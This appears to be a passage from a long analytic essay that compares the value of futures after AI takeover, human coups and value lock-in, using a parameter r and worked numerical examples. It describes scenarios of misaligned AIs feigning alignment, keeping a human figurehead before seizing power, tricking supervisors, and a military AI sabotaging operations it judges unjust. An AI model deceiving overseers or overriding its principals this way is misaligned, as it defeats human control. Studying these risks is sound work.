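| h | r | Averting a human takeover helps if q is |
|---|---|---|
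| 0.9 | 0 | below 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | below 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | below 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The objection is strongest for people who think that AI takeover would destroy nearly all value and that a human dictator would preserve most of it. It fails for anyone who shares Davidson's suspicion that r exceeds h, because on that view even a guaranteed AI takeover would be better than the dictator.

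People in the discussion disagreed about q. One argued that it would be low. Most humans would oppose a plan to seize a country, so a person using AI to do it has to trust the AIs and cannot rely on humans to supervise them. If the AIs hand over the power as instructed, alignment has probably gone well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Another participant thought this evidence was weak, because misaligned AIs might find a human figurehead useful for a while and take over later. This participant also saw stronger evidence for a higher q. If someone is able to seize the United States, the world has failed to take basic precautions against something that almost nobody wants, and it has probably been careless about alignment too.

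An example shows how much the first argument matters. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be going well or badly. Without a coup attempt, the chance of an AI takeover is 5% in the first case and 55% in the second, or 30% on average. If someone attempts a coup, the AIs hand over power 80% of the time where alignment is going well and 20% of the time where it is going badly, and otherwise keep power themselves. Given a successful human takeover, the chance that alignment was going well rises from 50% to 80%, and q is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15%, half the average risk. With h = 0.9 and r = 0, q is still above the limit of 0.1, so averting a successful human takeover would make the future slightly worse. With h = 0.8 instead, the limit is 0.2, and averting one would make the future better.

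But looking only at successful human takeovers is misleading, because people have to stop an attempt before they know how it will end. Half of the attempts in this example end with AIs in control, so with h = 0.9 and r = 0, an attempt leaves an expected value of 0.45, compared with 0.70 without the attempt. Preventing the attempt therefore gains 0.25, even though averting only the successful human takeovers would lose a little. If r were 0.5, the gain would fall to 0.15, because the AI takeovers that some attempts cause would be less bad.

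The participants also disagreed about how much danger would remain after a coup. One thought that a country whose AI was good enough for a coup might soon be able to end the international race too, at least if it had a large lead. The other expected reckless competition between countries to continue, in which case the new ruler might later lose control to misaligned AIs. Suppose 15% of coup leaders who would otherwise have kept control for good lost it this way. With h = 0.9 and r = 0, the expected value after a successful coup would be 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77. Averting the coup would then help as long as q was below 0.23, rather than 0.1.

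### Measures against both kinds of takeover

Davidson accepted that work against coups could affect the chance of AI takeover, and that people should be very cautious about measures that lower one risk by raising the other. But he did not think most work against coups would make AI takeover more likely, since the pursuit of personal power could itself raise that risk. If a winner can seize personal control of the world, rivals have more reason to race because they have more to gain and more to lose. Misaligned AIs could also gain influence by helping ambitious people against one another, as he believes the conquistadors did. And someone attempting a coup might train AIs to deceive auditors, put them in charge of weapons without proper safeguards, and carry out plans that no human fully understands.

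Many of the measures he and his co-authors recommend also address both kinds of takeover. Auditing a model for hidden loyalty to its maker might also reveal hidden goals of the model's own. Preventing staff from secretly altering a model makes it harder for misaligned AIs, or people they have manipulated, to corrupt the next model.

| Measure | Likely effect on human takeover | Likely effect on AI takeover |
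|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals and loyalties | Less likely by companies, possibly more likely by governments | Less likely |
| Security against tampering with models | Less likely | Less likely |
| Limits on what AIs can do, and monitoring of their actions | Less likely | Less likely |
| Clear rules for AIs in armies and governments | Less likely | Less likely |
| Openness about what AIs can do and how companies use computing power | Less likely | Probably less likely |
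| Merging the leading AI projects into one | More likely | Probably less likely |

Davidson was less certain about openness. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that openness would hinder that company, though Davidson would not trust any single company that much.

The last row shows the clearest conflict. Suppose a merger moves one percentage point of probability from AI takeover to shared human control, but also moves two points from shared human control to human takeover. With h = 0.9 and r = 0, the merger gains 0.010 and loses 0.002, so it is worth doing. With h = 0.3 and r = 0.5, it gains 0.005 and loses 0.014, so it is not. Two people could agree on how the merger would change the risks and still disagree on whether to support it, because they expect different amounts of value to be left after each kind of takeover.

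Some measures only change who is in a position to seize power. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of a well-meaning company that builds a secret loyalty into its models so that it can switch them off if a government misuses them. Audits would remove this protection as well as dangerous secret loyalties. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for the companies to stage a coup, but easier for officials to abuse their position. Even h is too coarse for judging these measures, because their value depends on whether a president or a chief executive would rule better and which of them is more likely to try to seize power.

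Filan pointed out that technical alignment does not prevent this kind of coup, because an AI army that does what the president wants is aligned. Davidson replied that the president could stage the coup anyway if the AIs only seemed aligned. They might then replace him, so solving alignment would decide whether he or the AIs ended up in control. If the coup will happen regardless, the gain from alignment is therefore h − r instead of 1 − r. With h = 0.3 and r = 0.1, that is 0.2 rather than 0.9, and if r is higher than h, alignment makes the outcome worse. Davidson added that if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, a sensible president would not trust an AI army. In that case, solving the problem publicly could make a coup more likely.

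One way to reduce this conflict is to make AIs that obey ordinary instructions but refuse to help anyone seize power. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to build a new regiment of AIs that are loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. An AI that follows the law itself might do it if nobody had told it not to create AIs that break the law. An AI with a broader concern for the law would refuse and report him. Companies could probably add this disposition without losing much business, since constitutional crises are rare and customers would hardly notice the difference. But some people in power might object. In another scenario, a military AI sabotages an operation it considers unjust, and the government replaces it with a competitor's AI that simply follows instructions. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that clear rules, agreed in advance with support from both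 parties, could prevent this.

Refusal also requires an AI to act on values that its user cannot easily override. Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* disagreed about how far to take that. One suggested never producing a "helpful-only" model, meaning one without the usual refusals, so that no insider could get one. Davidson called the idea plausible, and thought that companies could make such models for individual safety tests and then delete them. Another commenter worried that if developers gave a very powerful AI the wrong values, nobody could correct them afterwards, and wanted AIs that people can always adjust. The person who replied said that some built-in values are still essential, and that refusing to help with a coup is a natural extension of refusing to help build a bomb. But they conceded that training AIs to resist more elaborate misuse shapes their values more and more, and eventually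 becomes unsafe without better methods of teaching values. If the training went wrong, an AI that developers had taught to resist a dictator might resist everyone else too.

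## AI takeover compared with the lock-in of poor human values

Even without an AI takeover or a coup, people could also waste most of the future's value by using AI to make a mistaken moral code permanent. Alignment research would not prevent this and might make it easier, because a society can entrust its laws to AI systems only if those systems do what the society intends.

### How values could become permanent without a coup

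*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines value lock-in as a narrowing of the values that powerful actors might adopt. Many different values are possible beforehand, but afterwards these actors are very unlikely to leave a much smaller set. A treaty or a popular vote could cause lock-in, and the values need not be bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition covers both a rash decision to make someone's current best guess permanent and a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

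Their main mechanism is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In Forethought's summary of the idea, a dominant country or alliance trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The country or alliance then builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Later AIs' goals may shift as they learn, so it restarts the original AGI to check them, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant. Two rival countries could enforce a permanent treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty.

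The least certain step is keeping the AIs' goals fixed while they keep learning. A cautious institution could let many slightly different AIs vote on each hard decision. It could also forbid any reasoning that might change their values, even if that ended progress in philosophy. The second method would be especially dangerous if the original values were poor, because the society would have banned the thinking that might reveal its mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens.

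That claim is about what is feasible, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never change. But some leaders might build one for ordinary reasons. If AI greatly speeds up politics and war, even people who only want to be safe for the rest of their lives may need institutions far more stable than today's, and once they have built those, making them last much longer might take little extra effort. Small risks also add up. If a society had a 0.1% chance each year of settling permanently on one set of values, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years.

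Lock-in could also happen without enforcement. MacAskill points out that most future minds will probably be AIs that somebody designs, and that parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. If each generation made the next one share its morals, generational turnover might stop producing moral progress. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, so his estimate describes how much these events will decide but doesn't measure how far anyone can influence them.

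### Comparing the quality of civilisations

MacAskill points out that an AI takeover changes who runs civilisation, rather than whether there is one. Anyone who calls a takeover bad for the long run is therefore judging one distant civilisation to be better than another. Assessing lock-in requires the same kind of judgement, so they should not dismiss comparisons between human-led futures as hopeless.

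Someone who puts r at 0.3 has already estimated how good one civilisation would be compared with another. A person who expects r to be zero might deny making any such comparison. If misaligned AIs would fill space with machinery that feels nothing, a takeover is as bad as extinction, and opposing it only requires thinking that some value is better than none. But expecting r to be zero still involves a detailed prediction about the minds, or lack of minds, in a civilisation nobody has seen.

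The argument is about consistency, so a sceptic can also answer it by giving up the long-run case against takeover and supporting alignment only for the sake of people alive today. It also leaves a practical difference between takeover and the lock-in of poor values. A person might be sure that a democratic future would be better than an authoritarian one without knowing how to bring it about. MacAskill therefore adds that an event must meet three conditions to be worth influencing for the long run: it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good the future is. AI takeover plausibly meets all three, while a campaign for kinder treatment of digital minds meets the second only if something makes its success last.

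### Are human-led futures nearly alike?

The obvious reply to this argument is that human-led futures would be similar to one another. *Value is Fragile* holds that only minds with values descended from ours would build anything worthwhile. If that is right, the difference between American and Chinese leaders matters much less than the difference between either group and AIs. It would be easy to predict that people would do better than AIs, just as it is easy to predict that a person's novel will be better than a random string of letters. Predicting which group of people would do better would be much harder, like guessing which of two unborn children will write the better novel.

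MacAskill cites Carlsmith as well as Yudkowsky for this reply, but Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* also raises doubts about it. The essay examines why a small error in an AI's values might ruin the future. Two sets of values can agree in everyday life because there are few options to choose from. A being that could rearrange galaxies would have far more options, and the best one by one set of values might be no better than a random one by the other. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning, known as "extremal Goodhart", isn't limited to AIs.

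Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. If they took their values to extremes, though, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even people who agree about much more can want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering and might be satisfied with an empty universe. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of one perfect experience, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future.

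People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, so they might come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls strong agreement of this kind a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still thinks many humans would do far better than an AI that only wanted paperclips.

This is a problem for people who are sure both that r is near zero and that human-led futures are about equally good. If small differences in values ruin a future, it matters a great deal which people are in charge. If they don't, AIs whose values are only slightly wrong might also do fairly well, which would raise r. Carlsmith makes the second point, suggesting that how well people would do by one another's standards may be a clue to how well different kinds of AI would do. Someone could still hold that human values are close enough together to be safe and that AI values are too far away, but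 they would need a reason to think the danger begins somewhere between the two.

MacAskill argues that even similar human-led futures could differ greatly in value. For example, suppose that the best feasible future is worth 1, an AI-led future is worth 0.005, and a human-led future is equally likely to be worth 0.01 or 0.19. Both human-led futures are better than the AI-led one, but replacing the AI-led future with a human-led one gains 0.095 on average, while replacing the worse human-led future with the better one gains 0.18. If human-led futures were instead worth 0.09 or 0.11, replacing the worse with the better would gain only 0.02, and the critics would be right to concentrate on AI.

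The example shows that similarity does not settle the question, but it assumes we can tell in advance which human-led future is better. A large difference in value between those futures doesn't make the better one easier to identify.

### Why alignment and better values support each other

Even someone who only wants to prevent AI takeover has a reason to care how good human-led futures are. Suppose a takeover leaves 0.05 of the best feasible value and a human-led future is worth 0.10. Preventing the takeover then gains 0.05. If people improved their values enough to raise the human-led future to 0.30, preventing the takeover would gain 0.25, five times as much. The ratio r of the takeover's value to the human-led future's would, with no change in the AIs, fall from 0.5 to about 0.17.

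Reducing takeover risk also makes improving human values more worthwhile, because better human values are useful only in futures that humans control. With a 20% chance of takeover, raising the value of the human-led future to 0.30 adds 0.16 to the expected value of the future, and removing the takeover risk adds 0.01. Doing both adds 0.21, which is 0.04 more than the sum of the separate gains.

| Value after a takeover | Gain from replacing it when human-led futures are worth 0.10 | Gain when they are worth 0.30 |
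|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

The more value a takeover would leave, the more the case for alignment depends on improving human-led futures. Better human values triple the gain from preventing a takeover that would leave no value, and multiply the gain by 21 if the takeover would leave 0.09. In the last row, preventing a takeover makes the future worse unless human values improve.

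Some of the improvement in human values might carry over to the AIs, which learn from what people write and reward. If better human values tripled the value left by a takeover as well, from 0.05 to 0.15, the gain from preventing a takeover would only triple, also from 0.05 to 0.15.

Alignment can also work against good human values by making lock-in possible. Suppose a project lowers the takeover risk from 20% to 19%, but its methods lead governments to make their laws permanent too early, so that the average value of a human-led future falls from 0.100 to 0.099. If a takeover leaves a value of 0.05, the project gains 0.0005 from fewer takeovers and loses about 0.0008 from worse human-led futures, so it does harm overall. If a takeover leaves nothing, the gain is 0.0010, which exceeds the loss, and the project is worth doing. The small side effect matters this much because it applies to every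 human-led future, while the project prevents a takeover in only one future in a hundred. Without any progress on alignment, however, humans could not build institutions stable enough for this kind of lock-in, and misaligned AIs might be in control instead.

### How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the stakes

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor apply similar reasoning to timing. They argue that the benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. This is a reply to the common argument that alignment researchers should plan for AI to arrive soon, because the danger of takeover would then be greater and fewer people would be working on it. MacAskill and Taylor compare how much good a person could do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045,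 setting aside how likely each date is.

They assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best outcome, and that any of several failures would make such an outcome very unlikely. Fewer than 20 people might control nearly all the world's resources. A war or pandemic might do lasting damage. Too few of the people in power might have values that would become good after reflection. Even if enough did, they might stop reflecting too early, or fail to make deals with people who wanted other things. Each author guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming no AI takeover and none of the failures higher in the table. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

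| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and compromise | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

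Taylor and MacAskill both value the future most if the date is 2035. Preventing a takeover is then worth 1.29 times as much as in 2027 for Taylor, and 1.54 times as much for MacAskill. Compared with 2045, it is worth 1.93 times as much for Taylor and 1.58 times as much for MacAskill. However, Taylor's four percentages for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce her ratio to 1.75.

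The risks differ depending on whether AI research is automated early or late. If it is automated in 2027, Taylor thinks the United States has an 85% chance of gaining decisive power over other countries, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. Society would have little time to prepare, and she thinks a hasty lock-in of values that are not quite right would be particularly likely. By 2045, she expects the danger of an American coup to be much smaller, but she gives China a 50% chance of dominance and thinks this would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. MacAskill also expects power to be more concentrated if China wins. The estimates for 2045 therefore depend heavily on the United States losing much of its lead. The main reasons it might are that China may learn to make advanced chips and may expand industrial production faster.

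People who know the field and can start at once might still do most to prevent a takeover by planning for an early date. If their work could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035, planning for 2027 would be better if it could lower the risk by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. Forethought thinks a reduction that large is plausible, but recommends that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027. For work that improves futures without a takeover, it tentatively recommends planning for dates more than ten years away, when the chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher.

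In these calculations, MacAskill and Taylor define the value of the future after a takeover as zero, and assume for simplicity that nobody can change it. If a takeover instead left 0.02 whatever the date, subtracting this from MacAskill's estimates would raise the advantage of 2035 over 2027 from 1.54 to 2, because he gives the future such a low value even without a takeover. For Taylor, it would rise only from 1.29 to 1.32. The value left might also depend on the date. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that current AIs may be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from human text, and that AI is more likely to be of this kind if it arrives soon. If so, an early takeover might also leave more value. If a takeover left 0.02 in 2027 and nothing in 2035, preventing the later one would be 2.8 times as valuable as preventing the earlier one on MacAskill's figures.

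Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates differ far more between the two of them than between dates. For 2027, Taylor's future is almost five times as valuable as MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill thinks that "good enough" values may be rare and that perhaps only people with some sympathy for utilitarianism have them. A takeover worth 0.02 would make r about 0.1 for Taylor and 0.45 for MacAskill. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Before they began, they thought later dates would probably be better, and they had not fully appreciated how much Chinese dominance would count against those dates.

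Two people who work together closely have compared human-led futures, and agreed that American dominance would probably be better than Chinese dominance. But MacAskill also mentions a reason for the opposite view, which he credits to Taylor. If AI produces extremely persuasive false ideas, a state that controls information might protect its people from them better than an open society could. People can give reasons for these judgements, but the reasons do not yet support a stable ranking.

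### Could improving human values come first?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests that helping to achieve a truly great future is a priority for the near term, and "maybe even *the* priority". His case relies on the model of survival and flourishing, but a direct comparison with alignment needs fewer assumptions. Suppose that one project lowers the probability of a misaligned takeover by e and another raises the value of human-led futures by a fraction g. If there are no other dangers, the second project does more good when:

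g > e(1 − r) ÷ (1 − P(misaligned takeover))

With a 20% risk of takeover and r = 0, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth as much as making human-led futures 1.25% better. At r = 0.5, the equivalent improvement is about 0.63%. These targets are harder to reach than they sound because g is the improvement over the whole future, so most attempts will achieve much less than they appear to. If a reform has a 30% chance of lasting, it has to improve the futures in which it lasts by about 4.2% when r = 0, or by 2.1% when r = 0.5.

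People who think takeover is very likely reject this order of priorities. According to Carlsmith, followers of Yudkowsky say that arguing over whose values an AI should follow is like fighting over a poisoned banana, because it makes no difference who gets it if it kills everyone. The formula supports them when the risk is high. With a 90% chance of takeover and r = 0, human-led futures would have to become 10% better to match the benefit of lowering takeover risk by one percentage point. If r were 0.5, 5% would be enough, so the objection depends on both how likely a takeover is and how little value it would leave.

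Another objection is that the people doing the improving may have poor values themselves. MacAskill agrees that committing to one vision of an ideal society today would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. Such a state would probably have little risk of catastrophe, many competing moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. Some permanence might help to protect it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that institutions could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent later.

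That approach works only if people use their freedom well. They might if most humans would reach similar conclusions about what is good after thinking for long enough, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think is possible. In that case, changing people's current values would achieve little as long as they kept thinking, and the most useful work would be to keep them from stopping too early. If people would never agree, their current values matter more, but others are also more likely to see any attempt to improve those values as a mistake.

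## How different moral views weigh a future run by misaligned AI

Two people can expect the same events after a misaligned takeover and still disagree about r, because they care about different things. If happy machines filled the galaxy after killing every human, one person might call that a great success and another a total loss. Preventing a takeover is worth 1 − r, so this moral disagreement can change priorities as much as a disagreement about what AIs would do.

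### Barnett's case for neutrality

A total utilitarian adds up welfare, whoever has it. On the hedonistic version, welfare is pleasure minus pain, so only conscious beings count. On the preference version, welfare is getting what one wants. Barnett argues that alignment work is plausibly roughly neutral on either version. For the preference version, the argument is that alignment makes AIs want what people want, but AIs with other preferences would also try to satisfy them, and a satisfied preference counts the same whoever holds it.

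This argument fails on the hedonistic version if misaligned AIs would feel nothing. Barnett replies that an AI can have odd goals and still be conscious. An AI that makes paperclips might enjoy making them, and he does not see why a person's wish for a luxury watch is much worthier. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information in the same way. Global Workspace Theory, for example, ties consciousness to information that one part of a mind shares with all the others. Developers would probably train aligned and misaligned AIs on much the same data, so Barnett sees no strong reason to expect only the aligned ones to be conscious.

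Barnett thinks people show little sign of wanting to fill space with happy beings, though perhaps only humans, or AIs that share human values, would do so deliberately. Few people are total utilitarians, birth rates are falling, and people breed most farm animals to eat them. Many would rather keep a wilderness than build data centres full of happy minds on it, so AIs that cared less about wilderness might do better by utilitarian standards.

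He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Cost would mainly determine whether the AIs working for them were conscious, and misaligned AIs would face similar costs. A small population of very rich humans might even have less total welfare than a much larger population of poorer AIs.

Barnett finds some considerations favoring misaligned AIs and others favoring people, with neither clearly better. For a total utilitarian, this would put r somewhere around 1.

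### Value that somebody is trying to create

Greenblatt instead expects nearly all of the value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it. A computer running the best possible experiences might contain far more welfare than the same computer running even a mildly content delivery planner. For a total utilitarian, r would then depend mostly on how many resources humans and AIs would each devote to creating good lives, and on how good those lives would be.

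MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related argument that the best uses of a given amount of matter and energy are probably far better than almost all others. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the value of different uses of a galaxy, since it comes from people's memories of human lives, but minds unlike ours might have experiences that vary even more in intensity.

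Suppose each unit of resources spent on creating good lives produces 100 units of welfare, and each unit spent on anything else produces 1 as a by-product. If humans spend 5% of their resources on good lives, they average 5 + 0.95 = 5.95 units of welfare per unit of resources. If AIs spend nothing on good lives, r is 1/5.95, or about 0.17. If they spend 1%, r is about 0.33, and if they spend 10%, it is about 1.8. If neither humans nor AIs spend anything on good lives, both average 1 and r is 1, which is Barnett's neutral result.

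Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect humans to make an effort. Many of the richest people already devote much of their wealth to what they call altruism. People who live much longer, with advice from minds much smarter than theirs, may also reconsider what they want. Altruists would not have to be a majority. If 90% of all wealth belonged to people competing for status, they might bid against one another for land on Earth or the most beautiful stars. Altruists with the other 10% could then buy most of the computing power cheaply.

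AIs might be altruistic too, but Greenblatt expects their idea of a good life to differ from his more than other humans' would. He thinks thoughtful humans would tend to reach views like his after long reflection, whereas current training methods seem likely to give AIs complicated and somewhat garbled values. Even if AIs set out to create good experiences, he thinks the result could easily be worth a hundredth as much for the same computing power. In the example, AIs that devoted 5% to experiences worth 1 unit instead of 100 would leave r at 0.17, the same as AIs that devoted nothing to them.

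Barnett objected that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind, so an AI that gives itself intense bliss adds as much welfare as one that creates a second AI to enjoy it. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have little reason to create anyone else. Ten billion selfish humans would turn galaxies into welfare very inefficiently, and selfish AIs might too. The comparison therefore still depends mostly on the altruists. He also suspects that AIs built by current methods would want particular things to happen in the world rather than pleasant experiences for themselves.

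The weakest part of Greenblatt's case is his hope that people's values will converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people's would, even in good conditions. One of their reasons, which resembles Carlsmith's, is that people who agree today may want very different things once technology gives them more options. Those who value pleasure might choose unchanging bliss in which nobody wants anything, which those who value getting what you want might find worthless. People also hide unusual moral opinions to avoid trouble with their neighbours. If Greenblatt's values are rare among humans as well, his estimate of the human future's value would fall, and r would rise unless his estimate for AIs fell as far.

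### Handing the universe to aliens or to AIs

In his discussion with Barnett, Greenblatt estimated that handing the universe to aliens would keep 50–90% of the value of human control. He put the figure for AIs that had taken over at 10–30%, or an r of 0.1 to 0.3, so he rejects both near-total loss and neutrality.

Greenblatt prefers a future run by aliens to one run by misaligned AIs, partly out of fairness. Aliens would be in much the same position as humans, having evolved and built a civilisation, so he thinks we should be fairly willing to swap places with them. He also gives less weight to his own values that seem to be accidents of evolution. Both considerations are weaker for AIs. AIs that have taken over are also a biased sample, because the takeover is evidence that their makers failed to give them the intended values.

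Greenblatt asks us to imagine an AI that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text. Its developers then reward it for results, which in practice favours versions that trick their supervisors and pursue reward ruthlessly. He calls this scenario somewhat worse than the typical case he expects.

Barnett found the ranking bizarre because AIs learn from human writing and their makers try to give them decent values, and neither is true of aliens. He argued that evolution and culture also reward deceit, and that what people say they would do as dictator of the world may be quite different from what they would really do. He also doubted that a takeover was strong evidence of bad values. Greenblatt largely accepted that other minds face similar incentives to deceive, but said that the ruthless pursuit of reward worried him more.

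Neither position rests on much research. Greenblatt had spent about one day on the question, and he guessed that people whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it. His range is most useful as evidence that someone can care about alien and artificial minds, reject any special status for humans, and still expect a takeover to lose most of the future's value.

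### What remains of the neutrality argument

Barnett's argument shows that total utilitarians cannot conclude that a future run by AIs would be worthless just because the AIs are misaligned. They also have to believe that the AIs would be unconscious or would create few good lives compared with humans. Someone who opposes a takeover merely because the AIs would want different things is relying on a moral view other than total utilitarianism.

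Full neutrality is harder to reach. One commenter imagines a million value systems built from human moral concepts, of which people hold a thousand, including yours. If humans stay in control and weigh their values equally, yours gets a thousandth of the influence. If AIs pick up a random selection from the million, your expected share is a millionth. If you saw no worth in any other system, r would be 0.001.

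Barnett replied that the same reasoning should make us dread our grandchildren, whose values we do not know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. If it is a rare accident, future humans might lose it, and if it is a simple idea that many intelligent beings discover, AIs might too. The commenter still expected future humans to resemble us more than AIs would, partly because feeling pleasure, pain and empathy seems to be part of why people become utilitarians. This is a reason to set r below 1, but 0.001 is far too low for anyone whose values overlap with other people's, as most values do.

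Greenblatt raised another difficulty. If Barnett is right that people would mostly waste the universe on their own consumption, then both the human future and the average AI future are poor. The best plan for a total utilitarian would be to persuade humanity to hand most of its resources to AIs carefully designed to use them well. Designing such AIs would take a lot of alignment research, so even a pessimist about human nature has a use for it. But the persuasion might fail, which would leave the pessimist to choose between the two poor futures.

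### If people alive today count most

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can largely ignore r, since nearly everyone in the future it describes has yet to come into existence. They would care more about how many people a takeover would kill and how the survivors would live. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average. He gives a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that some survive, in which case about 35% of people would still die. Some would die because killing them helped the AIs seize or keep power, and others in earlier takeover attempts that failed.

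Other forecasts are much grimmer. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin gives numbers that imply about 89% of people would die if AIs took over. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that humans would fight back, so they would die as passive victims of industrial growth only if they lost all their power almost instantly.

The survivors might lose a great deal too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which goes well could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

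(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

In the simplest of Bostrom's models, this holds for any risk below about 97%. He then adds the possibility of waiting for safer AI.

The same figures also give a residual share for existing people, which is the number of years they could expect after a takeover divided by the 1,400 they could expect if all went well. This share doesn't depend on what the AIs do with distant galaxies. Suppose half of existing people die in the takeover. If the AIs give the survivors the new medicine, the share is 0.5. If the survivors just live out their 40 years, the average is 20 years and the share is about 0.014. With Levin's death toll, the two shares are 0.11 and 0.003. But if the medicine would have added only 20 years, the share would be 20/60, or a third, when half of all people die and the survivors go without it.

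Barnett himself cares mostly about existing people, so he thinks alignment is clearly valuable, although he opposes a pause in AI development. On a scale where aligned AIs built tomorrow have 100% of the value, he put misaligned AIs built tomorrow at 15%. For AIs built a century from now, he put aligned ones at 50% and misaligned ones at 25%, or half the value of the aligned ones. The gap narrows because by then much of what he cares about most, such as today's people and their relationships, would be gone either way. He had not thought much about the exact numbers.

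Greenblatt objects that a person who cares only about existing people should be indifferent to the torture of any number of future ones. He adds that if such a person values existing people's happiness in proportion to its amount, they should still care about distant galaxies, which could be used to run vast numbers of happy copies of people alive today. He suspects that most people who hold this view think extra benefits to someone already well off matter less and less. In that case, half of existing people dying would be terrible, but what happens to distant galaxies would be nearly irrelevant.

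### If the human species matters in itself

If half of all people are certain to die, the expected number of deaths is the same as if there is a 50% chance that everyone dies. For someone who values the human species in itself, the 50% chance of extinction is far worse, because four billion people could carry on if only half died.

If only the human part of the future counts, r can be low by definition, because AI civilisations add nothing, however happy they are. After a takeover, the human part might be a billionth of what it would have been. But this assumes that humanity should flourish and spread. If all that matters is that humans continue to exist, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction implies an r of about 0.75, as long as the survivors' descendants last. Human survival would then depend little on who is in charge, which may surprise people who say it is their goal.

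Barnett sees this preference as prejudice in favour of one species. He argues that someone who put the species first might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He would feel closer to an AI trained to behave like him than to the human species, and might not mind that AI having power at the expense of biological humans. Another commenter replies that many people do prefer humans, and that anyone who disagrees with so many others on this should be careful.

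Greenblatt's estimates don't depend on caring about the human species. He expects that even in his ideal future, ordinary humans would use only a tiny part of all resources. He thinks a trillionth would be enough to let everyone live as long as they want, although he is sympathetic to setting aside a millionth or even a thousandth. He wants human control for the chance to think carefully about what to do with the rest.

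### If preventing suffering comes first

Gloor examined what people should prioritise if they care most about preventing bad things, particularly suffering. He guessed that a view belongs to this group in practice if it treats preventing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. An empty universe contains no suffering, so on such views extinction may be better than a future led by either humans or AI. The table therefore compares the futures directly instead of using r, and its units of happiness and suffering are invented.

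| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value if both count equally | Value if suffering counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led | 99 | 1 | 98 | −1 |
| AI-led, with machinery that feels nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-led, with many conscious minds | 10 | 2 | 8 | −190 |

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally ranks a universe of unfeeling machinery as the worst of the three futures, while someone who puts suffering first ranks it as the best. If the two AI-led futures are equally likely, preventing a takeover still gains 94 units on average in the last column, even though the human-led future is slightly worse than nothing there.

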